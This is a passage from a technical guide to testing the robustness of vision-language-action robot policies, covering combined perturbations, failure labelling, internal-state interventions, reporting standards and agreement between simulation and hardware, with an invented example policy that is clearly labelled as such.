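OpenVLA-OFT at the middle severity is the clearest case of cancellation. It had 54 emergent failures and 55 compensated successes. The outcome changed in more than a quarter of the cases, but the net difference was one configuration, so comparing only the two success rates would suggest that combining the changes made no difference.

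At the mildest severity, VLA-JEPA failed in only 13.0% of runs with simultaneous changes. Three quarters of those failures (39 of 52) were on configurations that it had handled under each change alone, so testing each change separately would not have revealed them.

Combining changes doesn't always lower the score relative to the observed conjunction. For SmolVLA at the middle severity, compensated successes exceeded emergent failures by 5.5 points (interval +1.75 to +9.50). The interval for *I* excludes zero in ten of the 18 combinations of policy and severity.

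PredVLA shows a floor effect again. Paraphrases alone bring its success close to zero, and its simultaneous success is 1.2%, 0.0% and 0.2% at the three severity levels. Its outcome changed in at most 1.25% of configurations, but this reflects the floor effect rather than consistency. Emergent failures can't outnumber the cases that succeed under each change alone, and compensated successes can't outnumber simultaneous successes, so both had to be rare.

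### How much of this is chance

Chance alone can produce a compensated success, because the conjunction requires six successes while the simultaneous condition requires only one. One change may also have made up for another, as the name suggests. For instance, an error in the arm's movement might happen to offset an altered starting pose.

Suppose the changes have no effect and a policy succeeds at random in 95% of attempts in every condition. The chance of six successes in a row is 0.95⁶, or 73.5%, while the simultaneous success rate is 95%. About 25% of configurations would count as compensated successes and 4% as emergent failures, so *I* would be +21.5 points. A policy whose actions vary from run to run therefore gets a higher *I* than a consistent one. This makes the negative values for π0.5 and VLA-JEPA stronger evidence that combined changes do extra harm, and SmolVLA's positive value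 weaker evidence of compensation.

When Sawada and Kasahara reran these three policies with a new random seed, the rate of emergent failures changed by at most 2.25 points and the rate of compensated successes by at most 2.75. For π0.5 at the middle severity, emergent failures fell from 20.25% to 18.50% and compensated successes rose from 13.25% to 15.50%, so the difference between them shrank from 7 points to 3. The larger imbalances, for SmolVLA at the mildest level, VLA-JEPA at the two higher levels and π0.5 at the highest, also appeared in the rerun.

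Sawada and Kasahara conclude that the changed outcomes are not simply due to randomness in the policies. The replication is weaker evidence for this than it seems. A policy that fails at random would also have nearly the same two rates in a second run, though they would come from different configurations. The better check is whether the same configurations change outcome in both runs. Other testers can make this check because Sawada and Kasahara have released the outcome of every rollout.

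The results for OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA are stronger evidence, because these models return the same actions for the same input. Outcomes changed in 27% and 29% of their configurations, respectively, and random choices by the policy can't explain those changes. But a tiny difference in the images may still decide whether a barely stable grasp succeeds, so a changed outcome doesn't prove that two particular changes interacted. A tester could measure this sensitivity by repeating the runs with a negligible change, such as moving the starting pose by one millimetre.

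Hard tasks don't explain the pattern either. When Sawada and Kasahara kept only starting states from which the policy succeeds without perturbations, the two rates barely changed in almost all conditions.

The results support only limited conclusions. The tests cover one simulated robot arm and controlled changes, which may not resemble those a robot encounters in real use. The policies differ in design, training data and size all at once, so the results can't show why one performs better than another. The simultaneous condition always includes all six changes, so finding which pair or group of them causes a failure requires testing smaller combinations.

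### LIBERO-Pro2.0: combinations that defeat every policy

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* does run smaller combinations, and for each of its 20 pairs and triples it reports the weakest-single gap,

Δ = *p*(combination) − min *p*(single change),

where *p* is a success rate and the minimum is the lowest rate under any of the changes alone. A negative gap is common even without any interaction. Two changes that each leave 70% success, and break cases independently, leave 49% together, a gap of −21 points. The paper acknowledges that a negative gap doesn't by itself establish an interaction.

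The table gives percentages for seven of the combinations. The "fit" change alters the size or shape of an object or its container, and how the object has to go in.

| Changes combined | π0.5, weakest change alone | π0.5, combined | Range over five policies, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit, object colour | 70.0 | 12.5 | 9.2–12.9 |
| Fit, arm and gripper out of step | 70.0 | 12.1 | 11.3–12.5 |
| Fit, arm and gripper out of step, table texture | 70.0 | 12.9 | 10.0–12.9 |
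| Object dropped on the way, instruction restated | 66.2 | 17.5 | 0.0–17.5 |
| Object size, table texture | 80.8 | 80.8 | 73.8–82.5 |
| Object colour, table texture, lighting during the attempt | 92.1 | 86.7 | 75.0–86.7 |
| Destination occupied, arm displaced | 22.1 | 73.8 | 60.0–80.8 |

The first three rows are the paper's main evidence that robustness to single changes doesn't carry over to combinations. π0.5 succeeds in 70.0% of attempts with the new fit, 92.5% with the new colour, and only 12.5% with both. If the single and combined runs used the same starting states, at least 62.5% of cases would succeed under each change alone. Since only 12.5% succeed under the combination, at least half of all cases would be emergent failures.

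There are reasons to doubt this. Changing an object's colour doesn't change how to grasp it, and changes to colour and table texture reduce success only a little in combinations that don't change the fit. The first three rows are also the only ones of the 20 combinations that include the fit change. In those rows, all five policies score within four points of one another, although their scores for the new fit alone range from 69.6% to 87.5%.

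These scores are also close to the 12.5% a policy would get by solving just one of the eight evaluation tasks. That could happen if, for instance, the software misplaced the altered container in the other seven tasks when a second change was active.

The appendix doesn't settle whether the combined tasks were feasible. It requires the fit change to leave enough clearance and depth for the object to go in, but the team's video review seems to have covered only single changes. Single changes account for all 335 evaluation instances the team reviewed, since eight tasks and 42 kinds of change make 336 instances, one of which doesn't apply. The paper also gives no results by task for the combined tasks.

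The claim that most of these tasks were impossible is therefore an inference, and one result counts against its simplest version, that only one task was possible. Cosmos Policy, which was built from a video model, scored 12.9% with the new fit and colour. The published percentages are consistent with 30 rollouts for each of the eight tasks. If each task had 30 rollouts, 12.9% is 31 successes, so at least one came from a second task. The five policies may also share a real weakness, since they learned from similar demonstrations.

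The last row is odd in the opposite direction, because success is higher with two changes than with one of them alone. The five policies succeed in 18% to 23% of attempts when an object blocks the destination, but in 60% to 81% when the arm is also knocked out of position. Those higher scores are slightly below the ones for displacing only the arm, so the blocking object seems to have had almost no effect in the combined runs.

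The object may have failed to appear, or the displacement may have delayed the arm until the object had gone. Pausing the arm after the object appeared raised π0.5's success to 92.5%, which gives some support to the second explanation. If the delay was the cause, this would be a genuine compensated success, but it would result from the timing of the test and would be weak evidence of how well a policy handles two problems at once.

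The tester can look at the results task by task to distinguish a weak policy from a faulty combination of changes. If every policy succeeds on only one task, and it is the same task for all of them, the other tasks may be impossible, and the tester needs to check whether they can be completed with all the changes in place. The tester should also check the simulator's log to confirm that each change took effect in the combined run, with the same size and timing as when it was applied alone.

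## Examining rollouts: how the robot fails, and how it succeeds

A rollout scores zero whether the gripper picks up the wrong bowl or misses the right one. These failures need different fixes, so the tester has to look at what the robot did. *VG-Steer* (2026) describes two real-robot experiments, one with objects in new positions and one with different tasks. In the position experiment, all 31 failures of the base policy were missed grasps at the right object. In the task experiment, 11 of 16 failures were grasps of an object the instruction hadn't named.

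### Labelling a rollout

A label should describe what the robot visibly did and leave the cause for later analysis. *WorldFailBench* (2026) follows this rule and has a separate label for unclear failures, such as those where something hides the decisive moment from the camera.

For each rollout, the tester records:

1. Approach: the first object that the gripper touches or tries to close on. Passing over an object doesn't count.
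2. Grasp: the first object that the gripper lifts, and the number of failed attempts before that.
3. Placement: where each moved object ends up.
4. Steps: when each part of the goal first becomes true, and whether it stays true.
5. First error: the earliest event that departs from what the instruction requires.

In simulation, the tester can get most of this from the log of positions and contacts. The first error matters because it often causes later ones. If the robot picks up the grey bowl instead of the black one and then drops it, the failure began with the choice of bowl.

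| Failure | First approach | What else the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | Another object | The object is one that the instruction didn't ask for |
| Right target, failed grasp | The target | The gripper misses, slips or drops it |
| Ignored instruction | The usual task's object | The robot does the same when the instruction asks for something else |
| Failure to move to the next step | The right object for the first step | The first step is complete, but the arm stops, repeats it or starts the wrong step |

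*Spa-Bench* (2026) further divides wrong targets into objects of the wrong category and wrong instances of the right category. A robot that takes the grey bowl instead of the black one may respond correctly to "bowl" but not to the colour word. Taking the plate is a larger mistake.

A single rollout can't show that a policy ignored its instruction, because a policy that misread the instruction might make the same movement. To apply this label, testers therefore need to use the goal-changing instructions described earlier and record every practised task that the robot completes. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) includes such a record. With normal instructions, π0.5 completed the requested task in 96.0% of rollouts. With an empty instruction, it completed the task assigned to the rollout in 9.0%, but it completed some practised task in 94.0%. It completed the same task in 119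 of the empty-instruction rollouts, and that task seems to be the policy's default in that scene.

A robot can also fail between steps because it chooses the wrong action. In *APT* (2026), π0.5 failed all 20 trials that required a chain of sub-tasks. Twelve failures involved the wrong sub-task or a switch at the wrong time, and eight involved the wrong target within a sub-task. None was mainly a failure of physical execution.

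### Blind labels and a measure of agreement

People who expect one policy to do better may interpret unclear rollouts in its favour. The tester should shuffle the videos and hide the policy's name, the test level and the recorded result. Labellers can also work without seeing the instruction. They name the objects that the robot approached and grasped, and a script compares those names with the target. *Mulligan* (2026) applies the same principle to real robots by running the compared policies blind from the same starting states.

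A second person should label a random sample independently. Cohen's kappa then measures their agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed share of matching labels and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

Chen and colleagues used human labels to find out what policies do when an instruction or scene changes. One person labelled 381 rollouts of π0.5, and a second labelled 117 of them.

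| Labels compared | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Seven detailed labels | 73.5% | 0.61 |
| Five broader groups | 83.8% | 0.73 |
| Familiar behaviour or required behaviour | 90.6% | 0.78 |

With only two categories, the labellers would have agreed in about 58% of cases by chance, so the 90.6% agreement is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. It still supports conclusions about the two broad categories, but conclusions about the seven detailed labels are less secure. Chen and colleagues call the second labeller independent but don't mention any blinding.

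A tester can also ask a vision-language model to label the rollouts. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) gives such a model nine images for each rollout and asks whether the gripper touched the wrong object or failed to grasp the right one. The tester still needs to compare these labels with a person's, because a brief contact can happen between two images.

### LIBERO-X: failure cases and task labels

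Wang and colleagues describe selected failures of π0.5 at Level 4 of LIBERO-X. In three cases, the robot first took an object that resembled the target. It sometimes went for the right one later, but by then it had disturbed the scene or blocked the destination. In five others, it kept grasping irrelevant objects until time ran out. The last case is the multi-step failure mentioned earlier.

They call the five cases involving irrelevant objects "instruction neglect". The robot went for the wrong target in these cases, but the policy may have either ignored the instruction or misidentified the object. Repeating the cases with a different instruction would help show which happened. For the multi-step failure, they also suggest that the robot had trouble switching between steps, and a record of its second approach could help test that.

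LIBERO-X also labels the tasks themselves, in four ways. The table gives π0.5's success rates at Level 1.

| Task label | Success within each group (%) |
|---|---|
| Interaction type | Placing an object 65.8; changing a state, such as opening a drawer, 49.8; several types of action 48.3 |
| Number of steps | One 70.9; two 56.7; three or more 31.1 |
| Spatial relation | Surface 65.1; container 62.7; left or right 66.4; ordinal region, such as the top drawer, 62.5; relative distance 37.0 |
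| Object attribute | Colour 67.7; size 61.0; pattern 60.4; category 51.2 |

The groups overlap, since a task with several types of action also has at least two steps. A low score for one group therefore doesn't prove that the group's defining feature caused it.

Wang and colleagues interpret the fall in success on longer tasks as a deficiency in long-horizon reasoning. If each step succeeded independently at the same rate as a one-step task, a two-step task would succeed at the square of that rate and a three-step task at its cube. The table compares this baseline with the Level 1 results, in per cent.

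| Model | One step | Two steps, predicted | Two steps, measured | Three steps, predicted | Three or more, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 70.9 | 50.3 | 56.7 | 35.6 | 31.1 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 53.4 | 28.5 | 21.0 | 15.2 | 0.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 37.7 | 14.2 | 6.5 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| X-VLA | 37.6 | 14.1 | 12.6 | 5.3 | 0.2 |
| π0 | 37.5 | 14.1 | 9.8 | 5.3 | 0.0 |

Errors at each step are enough to explain most of π0.5's decline on longer tasks. The same holds at Level 4, where it succeeds in 28.5% of one-step tasks. If it did equally well at every step, it would complete 8.1% of two-step tasks and 2.3% of three-step tasks, and the measured rates are 6.1% and 2.8%. The other models do worse on long tasks than this calculation predicts, so they may also have a problem with sequences. Running out of time doesn't explain GR00T's shortfall, because it succeeded in only 1.3% of the longest tasks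 even without a time limit. But the longer tasks also involve different objects and actions, so only a record of each step can show whether the robot failed to switch to the next step or failed at the next grasp.

Task labels can also help the tester decide which rollouts to watch. When Level 3 rearranges the layout, π0.5's success on tasks that specify an object by size falls from 47.5% to 17.8%, a relative loss of 63%. On tasks that specify colour, it falls from 56.4% to 38.5%, a relative loss of 32%. Three of the other four models also lose a larger share of their success on size tasks than on colour tasks. A policy that had learned where the large bowl usually stands would show this pattern, and the tester could check for this by watching whether the arm first reaches for that spot.

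### What π0.5 did instead of the requested task

Chen and colleagues designed their 381 rollouts so that the required behaviour differed from the familiar one. They either changed verbs, objects or destinations in the instruction, or kept the instruction and moved objects. Labellers compared each rollout with the original task, the changed task and the other demonstrated tasks.

| Behaviour | Rollouts | Share |
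|---|---|---|
| Original task, exactly or approximately | 200 | 52% |
| Another demonstrated task | 59 | 15% |
| Mixture of familiar segments | 5 | 1% |
| Changed task, exactly or approximately | 101 | 27% |
| No coherent movement | 16 | 4% |

The first three rows, which together make up familiar behaviour, account for 69% of the rollouts. The share rises to 87% of 291 rollouts when we exclude the two kinds of change under which familiar behaviour could still be valid. These figures depend on the mixture of changes that the researchers chose, so they aren't estimates of how often π0.5 would fall back on familiar behaviour in ordinary use.

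The failures differed by suite. When a Spatial instruction named a new destination, the robot kept to the original placement in all 30 rollouts. When a Goal instruction changed in several ways at once, the robot carried out a different task it had practised in 21 of 30 rollouts. In nine Object rollouts, the researchers put another object in the target's usual place and shifted it by 10 centimetres. The robot followed that object to its shifted position every time.

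An automatic comparison supports the labels on Goal. For 87 of 99 usable rollouts with familiar behaviour, the nearest demonstration belonged to the task the labeller had named. GR00T-N1.7 gave similar results on the same 381 cases, showing familiar behaviour in 73% and following the change in 14%.

### Testing whether internal states cause the behaviour

In π0.5, the vision-language part of the network converts the images and instruction into a key-value cache, a set of stored values that the action-producing part uses. Chen and colleagues checked whether this cache shows which task the robot is about to perform. They took 45 Goal rollouts in which the robot had wrongly performed another practised task. For each rollout, they compared the cache for the altered instruction with the caches for the ten practised instructions, using the same starting images.

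In 34 of 45 cases, the nearest cache belonged to the task the robot went on to perform. Comparing only the words of the instructions identified that task in 22 cases. The cache therefore contains information about the coming action beyond word overlap, but this correlation doesn't show that the cache controls the arm.

Replacing the cache does provide causal evidence, because only the instruction behind it changes. In one experiment, the researchers kept the images fixed and, for a single decision, used the cache from a different task's instruction. The predicted movement shifted towards the movement demonstrated for that task. The average cosine similarity was 0.44, compared with 0.18 for other tasks, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

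A longer experiment replaced the cache at every decision with one from the start of another Object task. The arm ended nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 rollouts, compared with none of 200 controls. The corresponding intervention on GR00T-N1.7 redirected 121 of 200 rollouts. These results show that the internal state steers the arm. However, the replacement contained old images as well as another instruction, so the effect can't be attributed to language alone. No redirected rollout completed the other task, perhaps because the policy could no longer use live images through the cache.

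Tests on recorded images from a real UR5e robot arm measured the effects of the instruction and the images separately. Swapping only the instruction redirected the predicted movement in about three quarters of 48 pairs, while swapping only the images did so in about a fifth. The robot didn't carry out the predicted movements.

### A remedy: the same instruction with different correct actions

These interventions don't explain why training produced this behaviour. Chen and colleagues attribute it to the demonstrations, and they tested this by adding the mirrored and shifted training scenes described earlier, a method they call Equivariant Counterfactual Training (ECT). For each altered scene, they transform the gripper's path to match, have a controller replay it in the simulator, and keep only successful demonstrations.

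The new scene must also look different enough from the original for the robot to tell which action is right. Early trials on the Object suite mirrored scenes from front to back, which left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success in unchanged scenes fell from 94% to 24%. Mirroring from left to right, or adding a shift, avoided this drop.

The second part of ECT puts each demonstration and its altered counterpart in the same training update. If *s* and *a* are the original scene and action, *s*′ and *a*′ their counterparts, and *ℓ* the shared instruction, the update minimises

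*L*(*s*, *ℓ*, *a*) + *L*(*s*′, *ℓ*, *a*′),

where *L* is the ordinary imitation loss. The table gives π0.5's success rates with swapped positions, averaged over three training seeds.

| Training | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 52.7 | 38.3 | 41.3 | 12.7 | 36.3 |
| With altered scenes | 72.1 | 71.1 | 51.8 | 29.5 | 56.1 |
| With altered scenes in pairs | 74.4 | 70.8 | 55.5 | 34.7 | 58.9 |

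The three versions had the same number of training steps and examples per step, so this is good causal evidence that the altered scenes improve performance. Pairing adds a smaller improvement, but it also changes the balance of original and altered examples and makes each pair share its random noise, so the experiment can't isolate the benefit of training on the pair together.

On changed tasks, the full method raised average success only from 21.4% to 27.9%, while using altered scenes without pairing raised it to 29.7%. In every suite, success on swapped positions and changed tasks remained lower than on unchanged tasks.

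The share of labelled rollouts that followed the new requirement also rose, from 27% to 47.5%, and the share showing familiar behaviour fell from 69% to 47%. This comparison is weaker because the ECT policy's language model was frozen during fine-tuning and the official policy's was not. The change was still large for new Spatial destinations, where an automatic check found that the official policy completed the original placement in 29 of 30 rollouts and the ECT policy in 3. When the instruction named a different object, both policies still took the bowl. Every Spatial instruction in training names the same black bowl, so the policy never had to learn to use the object's name to choose what to pick up.

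ECT also helped on the UR5e arm. Each policy learned from 400 demonstrations, either all in one layout or spread over four. In positions not used in training, the one-layout policy succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts, the four-layout policy succeeded in 30, and the version with pairing succeeded in 35. On CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, pairing existing demonstrations raised the rate of completing five tasks in a row from 58% to 76%, although this result comes from one training seed.

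### How perturbations change successful rollouts

A successful rollout can also be worth watching. *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) shows π0.5 dropping a bowl, picking it up again and placing it correctly. The success predicate scores this rollout the same as a clean placement.

They measured successful rollouts on LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus by duration, path length, total opening and closing of the gripper, and jerk, which is how abruptly acceleration changes. If *x*ₜ is the gripper's position at step *t* and Δ*t* is the time between steps, the jerk at that step is

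‖*x*ₜ₊₃ − 3*x*ₜ₊₂ + 3*x*ₜ₊₁ − *x*ₜ‖ / (Δ*t*)³.

For each task, they calculated the percentage change in the average relative to the unperturbed rollouts, then took the median over the ten tasks in a suite. The table compares π0.5 with VLANeXt, an open VLA model, on the Spatial suite with a changed camera.

| Measure | π0.5 | VLANeXt |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate under the change | 69.7% | 68.0% |
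| Duration of successful rollouts | +22.5% | +4.2% |
| Average jerk | +24.1% | +3.2% |
| Gripper movement | +37.8% | +2.5% |

The two policies succeed about equally often, but π0.5's movements in successful rollouts change much more. A policy's behaviour can also change when its success rate barely does. With new backgrounds on Spatial, π0.5's success rate fell only from 98.8% to 97.1%, but its gripper movement increased by 26.4%.

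Across 63 combinations of model, suite and perturbation, behaviour tended to change more when success fell more. The rank correlation with the drop in success was 0.56 for changes in gripper movement, 0.52 for duration and 0.43 for average jerk, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Changes in path length were not significantly correlated with the drop.

Camera changes also made successful behaviour less consistent. On Spatial, the typical deviation from the median duration rose by 142% for π0.5, and the deviation in gripper movement rose by 335%.

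Looking only at successful rollouts can hide the harm a perturbation does. Suppose a policy normally succeeds either cleanly or after recovering from a bad grasp. If a perturbation makes recovery impossible, only the clean rollouts still succeed, so successful behaviour appears to improve. Higham and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for cases in which behaviour became more consistent. Comparing only configurations that succeed both with and without the change would keep the mix of cases the same. Some changes in movement may also be necessary, since an arm that starts further from the bowl takes longer to reach it.

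More gripper movement may mean repeated grasps, but the tester needs the event labels to know which objects the robot tried to grasp. The tester also needs to check the final position of the objects. *PermVLA* (2026) describes a success rule that accepts a pot lying on its side on the stove, or one that the gripper is still touching. Letting the simulator run briefly after success would show whether the pot stays on the stove.

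### When trial and error counts as success

A robot can start with the wrong object and still satisfy the success predicate if it has time to try another. Suppose the table holds the target and two lookalikes, and the policy can't tell them apart. If it picks at random without repeating a choice, always grasps cleanly and doesn't disturb the scene when it makes a mistake, its success rate depends on how many objects it has time to try.

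| Objects it has time to try | Success rate | First choice correct |
|---|---|---|
| One | 33% | 33% |
| Two | 67% | 33% |
| Three | 100% | 33% |

The longer time limit raises the success rate without improving recognition, because it gives the robot time for a second choice. LIBERO-X's tight limit excludes some of these successes, but a fast robot may still have time to choose again.

*Veo-Act* (2026) uses a stricter rule in its test of instruction following. A rollout fails if the robot reaches a wrong object first, even if it reaches the target later. Under this rule, the policy in the example scores 33% no matter how much time it has.

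In a kitchen, a robot that corrects its own mistake may be more useful than one that gives up, so the tester should report corrected successes separately instead of discarding them. The tester should also count wrong first choices that end in failure, because the robot may have knocked the target out of reach before it could try again.

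## Reporting the results and checking them on a real robot

The time limit, the training data and the size of each change can all move a success rate by tens of points. A reader who doesn't know them can't repeat the test or compare it with another.

### A minimum report

| What the tester reports | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| The claim, written before the test as a comparison between conditions | Choosing a claim afterwards to fit the results |
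| Checkpoint, training data, and any overlap with the test's objects, layouts or instructions | Treating a practised scene as new |
| Every perturbation, with its range, its unit and when it occurs | Ranking a small change in one factor against a large change in another |
| Unperturbed score, beside the published one if it exists | Mistaking a faulty set-up for a lack of robustness |
| Success at each level, with the number of rollouts and an interval | Treating chance as a difference |
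| Point drop and retention | Calling a policy robust because it had little success to lose |
| Single and simultaneous results on matched configurations | Blaming the change that came last, or missing emergent failures |
| Results for goal-changing instructions | Mistaking indifference to language for understanding |
| Time limit and success predicate | Comparing policies that had different amounts of time |
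| Tasks removed, with the reason, and evidence that the rest are possible | Counting impossible tasks as failures, or dropping tasks because a policy failed them |
| Outcome of every rollout, including the first object approached | Hiding different kinds of failure in one average |

Chen and colleagues handled two of these items well. They reported that they left out the LIBERO-PRO condition that changes the surroundings because its files were unavailable. In their real-arm tests, one of the varied training layouts overlapped with the swapped-position test, so they ran that test with companion policies trained without that layout.

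### The report filled in for an invented policy

Kestrel is an invented policy, and all the numbers about it are fictional.

| Item | Entry for Kestrel (invented) |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | Kestrel copes with a moved target, a lookalike and a reworded instruction, separately and together |
| Training | One run on 50 unperturbed demonstrations of each task; the test uses the same tasks, but training had no moved targets, lookalikes or paraphrases |
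| Perturbations | Target moved 6 centimetres to an empty spot; lookalike of another colour on a fixed free spot; one checked paraphrase per task; all in place from the start |
| Unperturbed score | 92%, against a published 93% |
| Time limit | 1.5 times the average demonstration |
| Tasks removed | 2 of 42, because a scripted controller could not complete them with all three changes in place |
| Rollouts | Ten matched starting states for each of 40 tasks, or 400 per condition |

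The intervals come from resampling by task.

| Condition (invented results) | Success | 95% interval | Point drop | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 92% | 88–95% | – | – |
| Level 1: target moved | 62% | 53–71% | 30 | 67% |
| Level 2: lookalike added | 42% | 33–51% | 50 | 46% |
| Level 3: instruction reworded | 38% | 29–47% | 54 | 41% |
| Lookalike alone | 85% | 79–90% | 7 | 92% |
| Paraphrase alone | 90% | 86–94% | 2 | 98% |

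Of the 400 configurations, 208 succeeded under each of the three changes applied alone. Of those 208, 72 failed when all three changes were combined. Another 16 configurations failed under at least one single change but succeeded under the combination. The net loss is 56 configurations, or 14 percentage points, with an interval from 8 to 20.

The tester also ran the unchanged scenes with instructions that asked for a different object. Kestrel completed the requested task in 18% of these rollouts, the original task in 65% and neither in 17%. At Level 1, it closed its gripper at the target's old position in 104 of its 152 failures.

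At most, these results show that the claim is false for this checkpoint on these 40 simulated tasks. Moving the target by 6 centimetres lowers the score by about 30 points, and in two thirds of the resulting failures the robot grasps at the old position. Combining the changes also causes failures that don't appear when each change is tested alone.

Kestrel keeps 98% of its success when instructions are paraphrased, but this isn't enough to conclude that it understands the reworded instructions. It usually carries out the original task even when given an instruction for a different task, so it may be choosing the task from the scene.

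### Judging a leaderboard claim

*PermVLA* reports enough detail to show what an average can hide. Its policy predicts the actions in a chunk one at a time. Ordinary training predicts each action from the ones before it, and PermVLA also trains the policy to predict an action from other parts of the chunk. Two control policies train only in the ordinary order. One computes the training loss once per step, and the other computes it twice to match PermVLA's computation.

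Each suite has its own separately trained policy. The table gives success rates on standard LIBERO and then on LIBERO-Plus, in per cent.

| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PermVLA, chunks of 8 actions | 88.6 / 61.9 | 97.0 / 50.2 | 90.2 / 43.2 | 34.2 / 10.9 | 77.5 / 41.3 |
| PermVLA, chunks of 16 actions | 95.4 / 69.3 | 89.4 / 50.1 | 69.8 / 37.1 | 32.2 / 16.2 | 71.7 / 42.9 |
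| Control, loss computed once | 93.8 / 63.9 | 88.0 / 48.0 | 62.0 / 32.1 | 6.4 / 3.0 | 62.6 / 36.4 |
| Control, loss computed twice | 95.2 / 64.3 | 65.4 / 35.7 | 64.8 / 32.7 | 23.4 / 9.6 | 62.2 / 35.2 |

A leaderboard of standard LIBERO averages would rank PermVLA with chunks of eight just above OpenVLA, at 77.5% against 76.5%. PermVLA's average comes from 2,000 rollouts, so chance could easily move it by a point. PermVLA leads on Spatial, Object and Goal, but on Long it succeeds in 34.2% of attempts, compared with 53.7% for OpenVLA. OpenVLA is therefore the better choice for tasks with several steps, despite its lower average.

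The control that computes the loss once is the most extreme case, scoring 93.8% on Spatial and 6.4% on Long. The 6.4% comes mostly from one task, putting a book in a caddy, where the policy succeeds in 60% of attempts. It succeeds in 2% of attempts at each of two other tasks and never completes the remaining seven. This control's overall score of 62.6% is almost the same as the other control's 62.2%, although the two differ by 22.6 points on Object and 17 points on Long.

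Averages over suites can also hide problems with language. PermVLA with chunks of eight averages 56.2% on the reworded instructions of LIBERO-Plus, but it scores 97.7% on Object, where the scene reveals the task, and 28.0% on Goal, where it doesn't. The same policy scores 90.2% on Goal with the standard instructions, so rewording severely hurts performance in the suite that depends most on the instruction.

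*PermVLA* also claims that its extra exercises make policies more robust. The fair comparison is between the policies with chunks of 16, because they differ only in how they were trained. On LIBERO-Plus, PermVLA's success rate is 6.5 points higher than that of the control that computes the loss once, and it is higher for all seven kinds of change. About half of the advantage comes from the Long suite. But PermVLA also scores higher on standard LIBERO. Dividing each LIBERO-Plus score by the standard one gives 60% for PermVLA and 58% for the control, so PermVLA succeeds more often under perturbation mainly because it succeeds more often in general. These ratios only roughly measure retention, because the two benchmarks don't use matched configurations and LIBERO-Plus leaves out many easy cases.

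Each of these policies comes from a single training run. The two controls minimise the same loss on the same data, but their scores on Object and Long differ widely. If computing the loss twice has little effect, random variation in training may be as large as many of the reported gains. The most convincing result is the advantage over both controls on Long, which is 25.8 and 8.8 points on standard LIBERO, but confirming it would require several training runs of each version.

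### Repeating selected levels on hardware

A simulated result may not hold on a real robot because of friction, camera noise, small motor delays or other differences. Repeating the whole test on hardware would take too long, so the tester repeats only the conditions on which the claim depends. For Kestrel, these are the unchanged scene, the moved target, the paraphrase and the goal-changing instruction. Running each of five tasks 20 times in each condition takes 400 real attempts.

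The changes tested on the real robot should include one that the policy handled well in simulation, here the paraphrase. If the robot fails under every condition, the problem may be the hardware or the set-up. If it succeeds with the paraphrase but fails with the moved target, the results match the pattern found in simulation.

The tester then matches the two versions of the test:

1. Build the same tasks from similar objects, and measure their positions relative to the robot's base.
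2. Train the real and simulated policies with the same method, the same number of demonstrations and the same variety of layouts.
3. Apply changes of the same size. A target that moves 6 centimetres in simulation should move 6 centimetres on the table.
4. Use the same time limit and success rule, and check them on video.
5. Mix the order of policies and conditions, so that a camera that slips during the day doesn't affect only one of them.
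6. Label each failure with the categories used in simulation.

Absolute success rates will probably differ between simulation and the real robot, so the tester compares how much success drops under each change, how the policies rank and what kinds of failure occur. If Kestrel's failures in simulation are mostly grasps at the old position, its failures on the real robot should be too.

Matching rankings in simulation and on hardware are weak evidence when there are few policies. The rankings would match by chance half the time with two policies, one time in six with three, and one time in 120 with five. The differences between policies must also be large enough to measure. If one policy succeeds in 12 of 20 real trials and another in 8 of 20, the 95% interval for the difference in success rate runs from roughly −10 to +50 percentage points, so their real order remains uncertain.

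### How closely simulation and hardware agreed in Colosseum V2

Morgan and colleagues rebuilt five of their one-armed tasks on real hardware, including raising a cube and taking a dish from a rack. They trained one ACT policy from scratch with 60 demonstrations per task and tested it under seven conditions: no change, a new object size, a new object colour, a new background colour, a new table colour, coloured light, and no instruction. They ran 20 trials for each of the 35 pairs of task and condition, 700 in total.

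Across the 35 pairs, *R*² was 0.49, which means that a straight line relating the two sets of success rates accounts for about half of their variation. The line was

simulated success = 0.86 × real success + 15.1,

in per cent. A task with 50% real success would therefore have about 58% in simulation. Some of the scatter is chance, because 20 trials of a policy that truly succeeds half the time will typically miss that rate by about 9 points. The simulated rates are more precise. The original Colosseum ran its simulated attempts one after another, which limited their number, but the new version's faster simulator allows 200 per pair.

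The agreement may also be largely due to differences in task difficulty. If lifting a cube is easier than taking a dish from a rack in both settings, the two sets of success rates will be correlated even if the perturbations have quite different effects in each setting.

Morgan and colleagues therefore also divided each success rate by the corresponding unperturbed rate. Simulation and hardware then differed by 12.3 percentage points on average. This comparison is better evidence about perturbations, though two of the seven conditions are easy to match. The unperturbed rate becomes 100% in both settings by construction, and removing the instruction should make little difference to ACT, which seems to ignore it.

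The result gives moderate support for using simulation to estimate how much a change in colour, lighting or object size will reduce this kind of policy's performance. It doesn't extend to instructions that change the goal or to moved objects, even though random starting poses caused much of the performance drop in simulation. The hardware test used only one policy, so it can't show whether simulation ranks policies correctly. Morgan and colleagues call for tests with more policies, tasks and perturbations.

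### The same weakness on a UR5e arm

Chen and colleagues' experiment on a UR5e arm includes moved objects. The table compares π0.5 on the corrected LIBERO-PRO test with the real-robot policy trained on 400 demonstrations in one layout.

| Condition | π0.5 in simulation, lowest to highest suite | One-layout policy on the UR5e |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar scene | 91.8–98.6% | 40 of 40 |
| Reworded instruction | 90.8–99.0% | 19 of 20 |
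| Swapped positions | 9.4–46.6% | 4 of 20 |
| Position not used in training | – | 3 of 40 |
| New object in a new position | – | 0 of 10 |

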